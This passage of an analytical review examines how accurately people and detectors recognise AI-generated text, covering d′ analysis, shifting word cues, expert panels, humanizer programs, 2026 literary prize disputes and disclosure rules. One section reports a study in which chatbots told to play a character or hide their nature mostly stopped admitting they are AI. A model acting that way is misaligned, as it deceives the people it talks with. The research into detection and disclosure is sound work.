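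d′ = (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / √(2² + 1²) = 0.45

A reader who ignored vocabulary would still have a d′ of 1. Considering vocabulary now makes the judgment less accurate, because word choice still varies from text to text but no longer helps identify AI-generated text, so it only adds noise.

The table also shows what happens if human writers adopt the words instead. It assumes that a reader who keeps the old weights also keeps the old cut-off.

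| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues work | 87% | 13% | 2.24 |
| AI text loses the words, and the reader carries on as before | 25% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Human writers adopt the words, and the reader carries on as before | 87% | 75% | 0.45 |
| The reader ignores the words and resets the cut-off | 69% | 31% | 1.00 |

The loss of d′ is the same whether the model or human writing changes, but the errors differ. When the model changes, the reader misses AI text but accuses no more people than before, so nobody complains. A change in human writing leads the reader to start accusing most of the people who wrote their own text.

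A cue can also reverse. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues summarised the signs of AI text that their experts had noticed, which included avoiding dashes. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* now treats the em dash as typical of AI text. A reader who still takes dashes as a sign of a human author would probably do better to ignore them.

### Five rounds with the same readers

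After the GPT-4o round, Russell and colleagues gave their five experts four more batches, each with 30 new human articles and 30 AI articles. The AI articles came in turn from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, o1-Pro, and o1-Pro with instructions to sound human. The experts' majority vote was correct for every article except one AI article in the first o1-Pro round.

Individual readers' scores were less steady. The table gives each reader's d′ after the log-linear correction, which makes a perfect score 4.3. The margin of error on each value is about 1, so only the large changes are informative.

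| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Annotator 2 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Annotator 3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Annotator 4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Annotator 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

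The average fell in the last two rounds mainly because of Annotator 3. The other four averaged 3.3 on GPT-4o's articles, 3.3 on o1-Pro's and 3.0 on the articles meant to sound human. Annotator 4 got perfect scores in the last two rounds.

Annotator 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary, had trouble recognising Claude's articles. Russell and colleagues point out that this reader had never used Claude and didn't know which words it overuses. But three of the other annotators hadn't used it either, and each identified at least 29 of its 30 articles. Annotator 5, the only one who had used it, identified 28. So experience with a particular model wasn't necessary, at least for readers who could rely on other cues.

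Annotator 2 also mistook nine human-written articles for AI-generated ones in that round. Those articles may have been harder to judge, or Annotator 2 may have started flagging articles on weaker evidence after finding fewer of the familiar AI words. Over the whole study, 31% of the experts' explanations for false alarms mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

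Paraphrasing hardly affected the experts, but some detectors did much worse, so people may still notice signs of AI in text that evades software. The experts' explanations mentioned AI vocabulary more often for the paraphrased articles (88%) than for GPT-4o's original ones (70%). GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so it could add more of this vocabulary the second time. The detector Binoculars, at a setting meant to avoid false alarms, caught 97% of GPT-4o's original articles but only 13% of the paraphrased ones.

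Annotator 3 identified 87% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-generated, but only 17% of o1-Pro's and none of the AI articles in the final round. The prompt doesn't explain the drop on o1-Pro, because it was the same one used for the first two batches. Annotator 3 looked more for signs of human writing than for signs of AI, and treated contractions, slang, and informal words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. o1-Pro often used contractions and colloquialisms. Annotator 3 never mentioned formality when explaining decisions in the Claude and paraphrasing rounds, but did so in 67% of explanations for o1-Pro and 83% in the final round.

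Without feedback, Annotator 3 had no direct way to learn that informality no longer indicated a human writer. But the share of articles Annotator 3 labelled as AI fell from 47–50% in each of the first three rounds to 8% and finally 2%. If the actual share of AI text hasn't changed much, a drop like that suggests that a reader's cues have stopped working, and anyone can check for it without knowing the right answers.

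The majority vote stayed accurate because the experts looked for different things. Annotator 3 called nearly everything human, so the majority could identify an AI article only if at least three of the other four experts caught it. If each of those four catches 95% of AI articles and they make their mistakes independently, at least three will catch a given article 98.6% of the time. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure all misjudged the one o1-Pro article that the majority missed, so the panel did share some weaknesses.

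Some AI writing habits persisted despite the instruction to sound human. The AI-generated articles in the final round used more varied names, often those of real people, but attached titles such as "Dr." to them much more often than journalists do. Still, annotators gave 15% of their judgments in that round the lowest possible confidence rating, and Annotator 1 mistook seven human articles for AI-generated ones, up from one in the first round.

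These results show that five selected readers could mostly keep up as the models changed over a few months. They don't isolate the effect of the model, because everyone read the articles in the same order and could have improved with practice while the task got harder. The experts also wrote down the cues they used before the final round, which may have sharpened their attention. The nonexperts never judged o1-Pro's articles.

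### How AI vocabulary has changed

The word "delve" was one of the best-known signs of ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because of LLMs.

Newer models have dropped some of the words associated with AI-generated text. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had LLMs released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and write titles for them. The newer LLMs had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". In titles, DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 nano favoured "via" and "beyond". Most of the LLMs used "furthermore" far more than people do, but GPT-5 nano didn't.

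Real papers have followed these shifts. Geng and colleagues extended each word's 2015–2021 trend to estimate how common it would be without LLMs. In 2025, "via" and "beyond" began to appear in titles more often than projected. In abstracts, "furthermore" rose sharply and then returned almost to its old trend, while "together" became rarer and then much more common. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell.

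Someone who learned a list of AI words in 2023 would therefore find some of them uninformative now. Most of the LLMs use "the" and "of" less often than people do, and this sign has lasted better, but a person reading one abstract can hardly notice it.

Writers may also remove words that have become known as signs of AI-generated text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several marker words fell sharply in early 2024, once people knew that LLMs overused them. The use of "significant", a much less conspicuous word, kept rising. A published list of cues may therefore become less useful partly because writers read it and avoid the words on it.

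Detection software also struggles with new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that Pangram, a detector that was nearly perfect on older models, labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as AI or AI-assisted after that model's release. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, a detector that had not been trained on text by GPT-6 Astra caught 40% of that model's proofs. Retraining it with passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 raised this to 79%, although those passages made up only about 1.5% of the training data.

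People might also need only a few labelled examples to update their cues. The Czech readers who got feedback improved within 17 pairs, but they were learning about AI text for the first time. People who already rely on older cues would also have to unlearn them, which could be slower.

### Human writing moves too

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analyses 490,000 English-language web pages. In that sample, the frequency of a set of 27 AI-typical words and phrases rose from 11.9 to 28.2 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and late 2025, then eased to 26.0 in early 2026. Em dashes kept increasing, from 5.8 to 11.2 over the whole period.

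These figures don't measure how much people's own writing has changed, because the pages include AI text. If "crucial" is spreading because people paste in chatbot answers, it is still a good reason to suspect AI, and it becomes a weaker cue only if people also use it more when they write for themselves.

Speech offers a better test, since people can't paste chatbot text into an unscripted conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports traces of AI-associated language in unscripted spoken English. Kosch and colleagues also cite Yakura and colleagues, who found the same marker words becoming more common in academic speech on podcasts and attributed the increase to ChatGPT's release.

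A word that is much more common in AI text than in human writing is still a useful cue if people start using it somewhat more. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with that of 2023–2024. In English, "dedication" became 62% more common and "importance" 11% more common. Suppose "dedication" was once 20 times as common in AI articles as in human ones, and the whole 62% rise came from human journalists. It would still be about 12 times as common in AI articles, assuming LLMs use it as much as before.

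Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are making human writing more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which includes randomised trials, concludes that people who write with LLMs produce more similar texts. But Kosch and colleagues did not find this trend in 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The papers' vocabulary became more varied, and the use of AI-typical words peaked around 2024 and then declined. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) also reports richer vocabulary after 2023.

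The disagreement may come partly from comparing experimental writing tasks with finished papers. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) adds that most studies mix changes in topic with changes in style and don't follow the same authors over time, but Kosch and colleagues included checks for both.

For detection, whether people are writing more like LLMs matters more than whether they are writing more like each other. Human writing can become more varied and still move towards AI writing. Shan and colleagues measured a more varied vocabulary in generated text than in human text, so the richer vocabulary in recent papers could be a step towards AI writing.

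Some of the change in writing has nothing to do with AI. At CHI, words were getting longer and papers harder to read before any author could have used an LLM. Such changes can mislead a detector. When Ren and colleagues trained a word-based method on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that LLMs had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was close to zero. A reader whose idea of human writing comes from older texts could make the same mistake.

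### Writers who expect a detector

People also change how they work when they expect someone to check for AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges picked the text of writers who had seen a warning about an AI detector as human 54% of the time, against 46% for unwarned writers. The details of the study don't strongly support the conclusion that warnings teach people to disguise AI text.

The study had only 21 writers, 12 of whom were warned. All of them wrote opinion pieces about remote work. Warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot and took about two minutes longer per piece, but their final texts matched the unwarned writers' on every measured feature of style. Most people in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word.

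One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges correctly picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the split narrows to about 52% against 48%. A few other warned writers also didn't use the chatbot for some tasks, so part of the remaining difference could come from human-written text.

The published significance test (p = 0.0002) assumes that all 1,999 judgments are independent, but they concern just 41 texts. Judges picked individual texts as human 30% to 62% of the time for unwarned writers and 31% to 77% of the time for warned ones. Because the texts varied so much and there were so few writers, I would put the gap between the two groups at roughly two standard errors, not the 3.7 that the published test implies. Excluding the writer who avoided the chatbot reduces it to little more than one standard error.

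### Whether people are losing ground

Within single studies, readers have sometimes found text from newer models harder to recognise. They did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 in Clark and colleagues' experiment, and worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4 in Zhao and colleagues'. *Can Humans Tell?* found no reliable difference between six models, but its readers showed so little ability with any of them that there was little room for a decline.

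Comparisons across years are much weaker evidence, because the texts, prompts and readers change along with the models. Readers in Clark and colleagues' 2021 study were right 57.9% of the time about GPT-2, and readers in Kalashnikova and colleagues' 2026 study were right about 59% of the time. These similar scores don't show that nothing changed in those five years.

Differences between models other than their age can make detection seem to change over time. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) tested software that marks the AI-written parts of a text. The software's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 higher for each year later that a model was released, so newer models appeared easier to detect. Tolstykh and colleagues conclude that this trend arose because the oldest models in the test were also the smallest, and the detector had been trained on few examples of their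 writing.

The German chat messages in Laubrock's study are the best counterexample to a general decline. Students wrote the human messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the others, often imitating a particular student's style. Although each message was only 25 words long, people in a separate experiment reached an AUC of 0.82, equivalent to picking out the AI message 82% of the time when shown one of each kind. About four in five messages were AI-written, but the AUC doesn't depend on that proportion.

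But Shu and colleagues' volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time about Reddit posts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten, even with feedback. Studies using the same model therefore produced one of the better results for human readers and one of the worst. Differences between studies can evidently affect results much more than a new model does, so neither result shows whether people are getting worse at recognising AI-generated text.

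Readers may also be gaining experience while the models improve. Yuan and colleagues separated these effects for LLM judges by giving 15 LLMs the same writing prompts and having each LLM judge all the resulting texts. Averaged over the judges, accuracy was 80% for text by the older Llama 3.3 and 73% for text by the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The newest texts were harder to judge, but the improvement from older to newer judges was much larger than this drop in accuracy. People don't improve the way LLMs do, but studies of human readers need the same kind of test to separate the two effects.

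### How to measure drift

Researchers could measure how people's ability to recognise AI text changes by repeating one experiment every year with two sets of texts. The first set would stay the same, with AI texts from today's models. The AI texts in the second set would come from giving the same prompts to that year's models. New readers from the same population would judge texts from both sets, without feedback.

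Suppose the results, in d′, looked like this:

| Readers | AI text from 2026 | AI text from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.40 | – |
| 2028 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Readers would have gained 0.20 in d′ on the old texts, but the newer models would have cancelled the gain. Someone who tested each year's readers only on that year's models would therefore find a d′ of 0.40 both times and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

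About 125 readers a year would give an 80% chance of detecting a d′ gain of 0.20 on the old texts, if each reader judged 20 AI and 20 human texts from each set and readers' true d′ had a standard deviation of 0.4. The study should spread several hundred texts across the readers, so that a few unusual ones can't determine the result. It should also report c, since readers who hear more about AI each year may become more inclined to call any text AI-generated without getting better at telling the two apart.

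A separate panel of returning readers could show how individuals adapt, including whether readers such as Annotator 3 recover after more contact with a new model. Each time, the readers would need texts from the fixed set that they hadn't seen before, and researchers would have to ask how they had used LLMs since the last test.

The human texts need as much care as the AI ones. If they all dated from before ChatGPT, readers could recognise them by their topics, and the study would miss any change in how people write. Each year's set should include new human writing, but Ren and colleagues warn that recent text verified as human is expensive to obtain. Laubrock's students wrote their messages in class for the study, but Laubrock still couldn't rule out that some had used AI. Supervised writing without internet access would be safer.

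Researchers would also have to generate and store the first set of AI texts soon, because they can't collect new text from a model that is no longer available. Yuan and colleagues found that companies had already withdrawn many of the early models the team wanted to test.

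## Relying on human judgment in moderation, teaching and oversight

In the first round of Russell and colleagues' study, where half of the articles were AI-written, the five experts flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones. If the same readers were deciding which essays to investigate or which reviews to delete, and AI text was rarer, a much larger share of the people they flagged would have written their own text.

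### How often a flag is right

Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. An expert would flag about 46 of them, along with about 31 of the 950 human essays, so only 60% of the flags would be right. An ordinary reader with a hit rate of 59% and a false-alarm rate of 41% would flag about 30 AI essays and 390 human ones. Only 7% of those flags would be right, hardly better than the 5% expected from picking essays at random.

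If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

| Share of texts that are AI | Expert's flags that are right | Ordinary reader's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 1% |
| 5% | 60% | 7% |
| 20% | 88% | 26% |
| 50% | 97% | 59% |

The figures in the experts' column are uncertain because their 3.3% false-positive rate comes from only five mistakes in 150 judgments of human articles. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Across that range, if 5% of texts are AI-generated, between 40% and 80% of the experts' flags would be right. For 95% of flags to be right, an expert could wrongly flag only about one human essay in 390. Showing that a reader's error rate is this low would take a test with more than 1,100 human texts and no false alarms, and few people would agree to read that many.

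Moderators sometimes want to know how much AI text a site contains, without accusing anyone. They can estimate this from the share of texts that readers flag, R:

b = (R − F) / (H − F)

The formula works well for accurate readers but not for ordinary ones, because a small error in their assumed false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If ordinary readers flag 41.9% of texts and their false-alarm rate is taken to be 41%, the formula estimates that 5% of the texts are AI-generated. If the false-alarm rate is actually 39%, the estimate rises to 14.5%.

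### What each mistake costs

A reader's best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each mistake is. If we ignore any extra reward for correct answers, it is

c = ln{ [P(human) / P(AI)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] } / d′

The table applies this to an expert with a d′ of 3.29 when 5% of texts are AI.

| What a flag leads to | Cost of a false alarm, compared with a miss | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
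|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look | One twentieth | 95% | 5% | 49% |
| Deletion of a post | Equal | 77% | 0.6% | 88% |
| An accusation of cheating | Ten times | 52% | 0.06% | 98% |

The values for how bad each error is are made up, and the smallest percentages depend on the theory's bell curves being accurate far from their centres, which nobody has checked for readers of AI text. Still, the same person should clearly use very different standards for different jobs. In the experiment, the experts' criterion was only +0.19. If 5% of texts were AI-generated, that criterion would be best only if missing an AI text were about ten times as bad as accusing an honest writer. A teacher should treat the false accusation as much worse than the miss.

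For an ordinary reader, with a d′ of 0.46, the best policy is never to flag anything, even if the two mistakes are equally bad. The reader's impressions are too weak to outweigh a base rate of 5%. If a flag only leads to a second look that takes little effort, flagging is worthwhile according to the formula, but ordinary readers would flag about 46% of everything they read.

### Asking several readers

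A majority vote among good readers is much more reliable than one reader's judgment. If five experts judge independently, at least three will flag an AI text 99.7% of the time and a human text 0.03% of the time. If 5% of the texts were AI-generated, the majority would be correct on about 99% of the texts it flagged, compared with 60% for one expert.

Readers near chance gain very little from a majority vote. If five people each had the nonexperts' hit rate of 56.7% and false-alarm rate of 52.5%, their majority would flag 62% of AI texts and 55% of human ones. The d′ would rise from 0.11 to 0.20, but the false-alarm rate would rise too, because each person flags more than half of the human texts as AI.

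These figures assume that readers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they rely on the same cues. Suppose 1% of human articles look so much like AI text that every expert flags them, and the experts' other mistakes are independent. Each expert still has a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, but the majority's rate is now about 1%, and only 84% of its flags are right. Adding more experts wouldn't help, because they would all flag the same articles.

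Averaging readers' ratings has a similar limit. If n readers have the same d′ and their impressions of similar texts have a correlation of ρ, the average of their ratings has a sensitivity of

d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

With 25 ordinary readers, this score would be 2.3 if their impressions were independent, but 0.8 if the correlation between them were 0.3. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of readers would reach only 0.84. A few good readers who look for different things would therefore be better than a crowd.

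Good readers are expensive, however. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article, so five opinions on one article cost $10. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking a text of about 750 words costs 38 cents with the detector Pangram 4.1 and about 3 cents with the LLM GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Readers compared with detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest comparing detectors under what they call a policy cap. A school or company first decides the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, such as 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's cut-off on a sample of human texts to stay within that limit, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. This avoids comparing raw scores, since a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different products.

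One study tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, along with an older free one, on 1,992 human passages and matching passages by four LLMs from 2025. When the share of human passages wrongly flagged as AI was capped at 0.5%, Pangram still caught about 99% of AI passages. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did badly under the strictest cap and much better when the cap was 1%. The free detector was unsuitable at any setting.

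We can use d′ to apply the same 0.5% cap on false alarms to people. An expert with a d′ of 3.29 would then catch 76% of AI texts, and an ordinary reader with a d′ of 0.46 would catch 2%. The people and the detectors judged different texts, but the gap between ordinary readers and Pangram is far too large for the difference in texts to explain.

The 1,992 human passages in the study are too few to verify its strictest cap on false alarms, 0.01%. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%. In the later test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts, which lowers this limit to about 0.03%. That limit applies to texts like the ones tested, which excluded foreign-language texts and some doubtful web pages.

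Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest and report some funding from a Google Cloud research programme. The study by Desai and colleagues has an author at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models were among the best in the test.

Detectors do much worse on edited and disguised text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and on versions that an LLM had rewritten. Pangram provided access to its software. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–2015. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the abstracts that an LLM had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Each detector flagged 4% or less of the LLM's versions after they went through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

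Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is riskier for a writer than deliberate evasion. But their prompt asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many universities would consider it correct to flag such text. The result for disguised text is harder to dismiss. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to another humanizer, StealthGPT, so doing well against one humanizer evidently doesn't guarantee doing well against another.

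In the same study, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023–2025, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Nobody knows which of these abstracts were written with AI, so the flags could be false alarms or real AI use. Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, so the usual style of those fields can't fully explain the newer flags. Some of the newer authors most likely used an LLM, but human writing in those fields may also have changed.

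### Combining people and software

Many organisations would like a person to make the final decision. They could show that person the detector's result, but people aren't very good at knowing when to accept advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI system's advice with having a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decide when they disagree. The second method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. When the AI was right and a person had first disagreed with it, that person accepted its advice only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

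The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews, but not recognising AI text. The difference matters because the method needs people who can do the task. If everyone's mistakes are independent, it works like a majority vote between two people and the software. With p for the people's accuracy and q for the software's, its accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

Suppose a detector classifies 97% of texts correctly. Combining it with ordinary readers, who are right 59% of the time, lowers accuracy to 82%. Combining it with experts who are right 95% of the time raises accuracy to 99%. Readers must be right at least 85% of the time for the combination to beat the detector alone. Berger and colleagues found a similar limit with the hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51% of the time on their own. Their method sometimes did worse on these reviews than giving people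 advice with an explanation.

An organisation could instead act only when a reader and a detector both flag a text. Suppose again that 5% of texts are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts. Used alone, it would be right in 91% of the cases it flags. If an expert also had to agree, 99.7% of flags would be right, and the pair would still catch 92% of AI texts. With an ordinary reader in place of the expert, only 94% of flags would be right, and the pair would miss more than four in ten AI texts.

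A reader can check a detector's result independently only by judging the text before seeing that result. The teachers in Du and colleagues' experiment gave the same paper much lower marks when they were shown a made-up report that it was mostly AI-generated, so their opinions afterwards couldn't have served as a separate check on the report. Even if the reader judges first, the two checks wouldn't be independent if the reader and the detector both reacted to the same formal style.

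There are also good reasons to involve people who can't recognise AI prose. A teacher can ask students to explain an argument, compare an essay with their earlier work, and find out whether the course allowed the help they used. A person can give reasons for a decision, hear the accused student's side and take responsibility for a mistake. Karr and colleagues recommend that if universities use detectors at all, they treat the result as one part of a wider review that also considers drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work.

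### Suspicion in everyday practice

Outside experiments, people often accuse writers of using AI without anyone learning whether the accusation was right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and classified 38 (4.4%) as expressing suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category.

Two of the accusations were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they were almost certainly wrong. They suggest that some reviewers use "AI-generated" to mean generic or repetitive. Most of the other books came out recently enough to contain AI text, so we can't estimate from these two how often reviewers are wrong.

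A fifth of the reviews that made a clear accusation gave no evidence. Other reviewers pointed out that the author didn't seem to exist, or that the pictures showed the wrong plants. A moderator can check these signs of careless production without judging the prose. The study treats several reviewers accusing the same book as stronger evidence. This is only partly justified, because reviewers can read each other's complaints before writing their own.

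Wikipedia has the same difficulty. Ten flags that only link to the editors' noticeboard could amount to one person's opinion.

Survey researchers at least have some evidence besides the text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people on the websites Prolific and Mechanical Turk to answer questions about drones, and recorded when they copied and pasted. Two researchers also rated how likely each person's answers were to come from an LLM. In the 199 surveys that allowed pasting, Xu and Malkin used the logs and participants' admissions to identify 46 suspected LLM users.

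The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that the raters suspected between 62% and 76% of those 46 people, and 4–5% of the others. The raters did much better than ordinary readers do in most experiments. Xu and Malkin think this was probably because few participants tried to hide what they were doing. We don't know the raters' true accuracy, since someone can paste an answer they wrote elsewhere, or retype one from a chatbot.

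Judging by the logs and admissions, 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk used LLMs in the standard version of the survey. If raters had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on both websites, their suspicions would be right 57% of the time on Prolific and 99% of the time on Mechanical Turk.

A well-chosen survey question can also provide a clue to LLM use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected LLM users named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 people. That answer would still have missed about two-thirds of the suspected users. Moderators usually can't ask such questions because they have to judge what someone has already posted.

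### The prize disputes of 2026

The most public arguments about AI text this year have been over literary prizes. In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Readers on social media soon claimed that the story's style resembled a chatbot's. According to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), Pangram checked every winning story since 2012 and reported at least some AI use in Nazir's and those of two other writers. Nazir says the story is his own work.

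*Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), said the magazine had asked Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but also pointed out passages that didn't fit. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Rausing added that perhaps nobody would ever know the truth.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, decided not to use AI detectors because it considered their results inconsistent. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), the foundation instead examined the regional winners' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped documents, and concluded that the winners had not used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* had already ended its partnership with the foundation.

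Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was a few months early, rather than naive, in asking Claude about the story, because the newest LLMs recognise AI text so well. Their tests support this for texts whose authors are known, but don't show who wrote this story. The team also notes that the review cleared Nazir.

A similar dispute followed in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* suggested that the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, was AI-generated, partly because Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza denied using AI and kept the prize. According to the prize's *Press* page, a review found no evidence of AI use. The review included interviews and an independent forensic analysis of four drafts, which showed up to 27 hours of writing and editing.

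*The Atlantic* defended its article partly by saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear all 25 about 7% of the time. The tests on thousands of texts are a much better reason to take Pangram's result seriously.

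But even rare false alarms add up when people check many texts. The Commonwealth prize had 7,806 entries this year. If a detector wrongly flagged one human story in 3,000, checking every entry would produce two or three false accusations. Anyone who heard only about the flagged stories would find the evidence against them overwhelming.

Choosing whom to check can also be unfair, even if the detector isn't. NPR reports that all the authors accused in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and the chair of the Caine Prize calls this racism. If people check only the authors they already find suspicious, only those authors risk a false alarm. A 2023 study found that many detectors often misclassified English by non-native writers as AI-generated, but NPR says that most studies of Pangram, a later detector, found no such false alarms. Checking every shortlisted story the same way would remove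 the bias in selection, though not any bias in the detector.

Neither prize dispute can show how accurate readers or detectors are. The reviews and Pangram's results disagree, and no outside party knows for certain how the authors wrote. Treating either source as the truth would make the other look unreliable, but only by assuming the answer.

### Disclosure, provenance and drafts

Since most readers can't reliably recognise AI text, rules that depend on them noticing it will often fail. The EU AI Act partly depends on people noticing, because it requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well-informed and observant. But people in the UC San Diego experiments usually took GPT-4.5 for the human when it played a character, so a company shouldn't assume its chatbot is obviously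 AI just because its own staff can tell.

The Act also covers finished text. Providers must mark generated text in a way that software can detect, except when the AI only helps with standard editing. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Newspaper readers may therefore see no label on an article written by an LLM. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026.

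These rules sensibly place the duty on people who know where the text came from, since readers usually don't. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. A website can label the chatbot, but companies that build products on a model may leave the label out. Developers can put a hidden signal, or watermark, in the output, but checking for it requires the right software. The third way, which they recommend, is to train the model to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

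Researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, using 7,000 text and 42,000 voice interactions. Models often told the truth under ordinary instructions, but much less often when playing a character. Instructions to hide that they were AI could almost entirely stop them from admitting it. So asking a chatbot what it is can help in ordinary use, but it offers little protection against a fraudster who controls the instructions. It can't help with a finished essay, because the reader has only the text.

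A missing label is also weak evidence that a person wrote something. If half of all texts are AI-written and 60% of those carry a label, 29% of the unlabelled texts are still AI-written. Readers who take a missing label as proof that a person wrote the text could be more easily deceived than they would be without labels.

Writers have a reason not to disclose AI use voluntarily. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. It also describes a study of self-published fiction in which books with a lot of detected AI text sold well and none disclosed it. In the drone survey, all 150 people on Prolific said they had not used AI, although five appeared to have used it, based on the logs. Xu and Malkin had told them that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.

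Teachers can check drafts and revision histories instead of judging style, but these checks can also be wrong. Suppose an essay has a 60% chance of being AI-written after an expert flags it, and the teacher asks for drafts. If 90% of honest students and 20% of those who used AI can produce convincing drafts, seeing such drafts lowers the chance to 25%, and not seeing them raises it to 92%. If half of the students who used AI could fake convincing drafts, seeing them would lower the chance only to 45%.

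Nobody seems to have measured these rates for the kind of review that the two prizes carried out. A file with 27 hours of editing is some evidence of human authorship, but it can't prove that every sentence originated with that person, since people can also spend hours revising a chatbot's draft. A writer who dictates on a phone or works on paper may have little editing history to show, even if they used no AI.

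Asking for this evidence in advance would be fairer. If a teacher tells the whole class to keep drafts and be ready to discuss their essays, honest students can prepare, and nobody has to produce records just because their prose sounded suspicious. The Caine Prize is moving in this direction for 2027 by requiring publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any AI use, giving judges guidance on raising concerns, and publishing its process for reviewing them.
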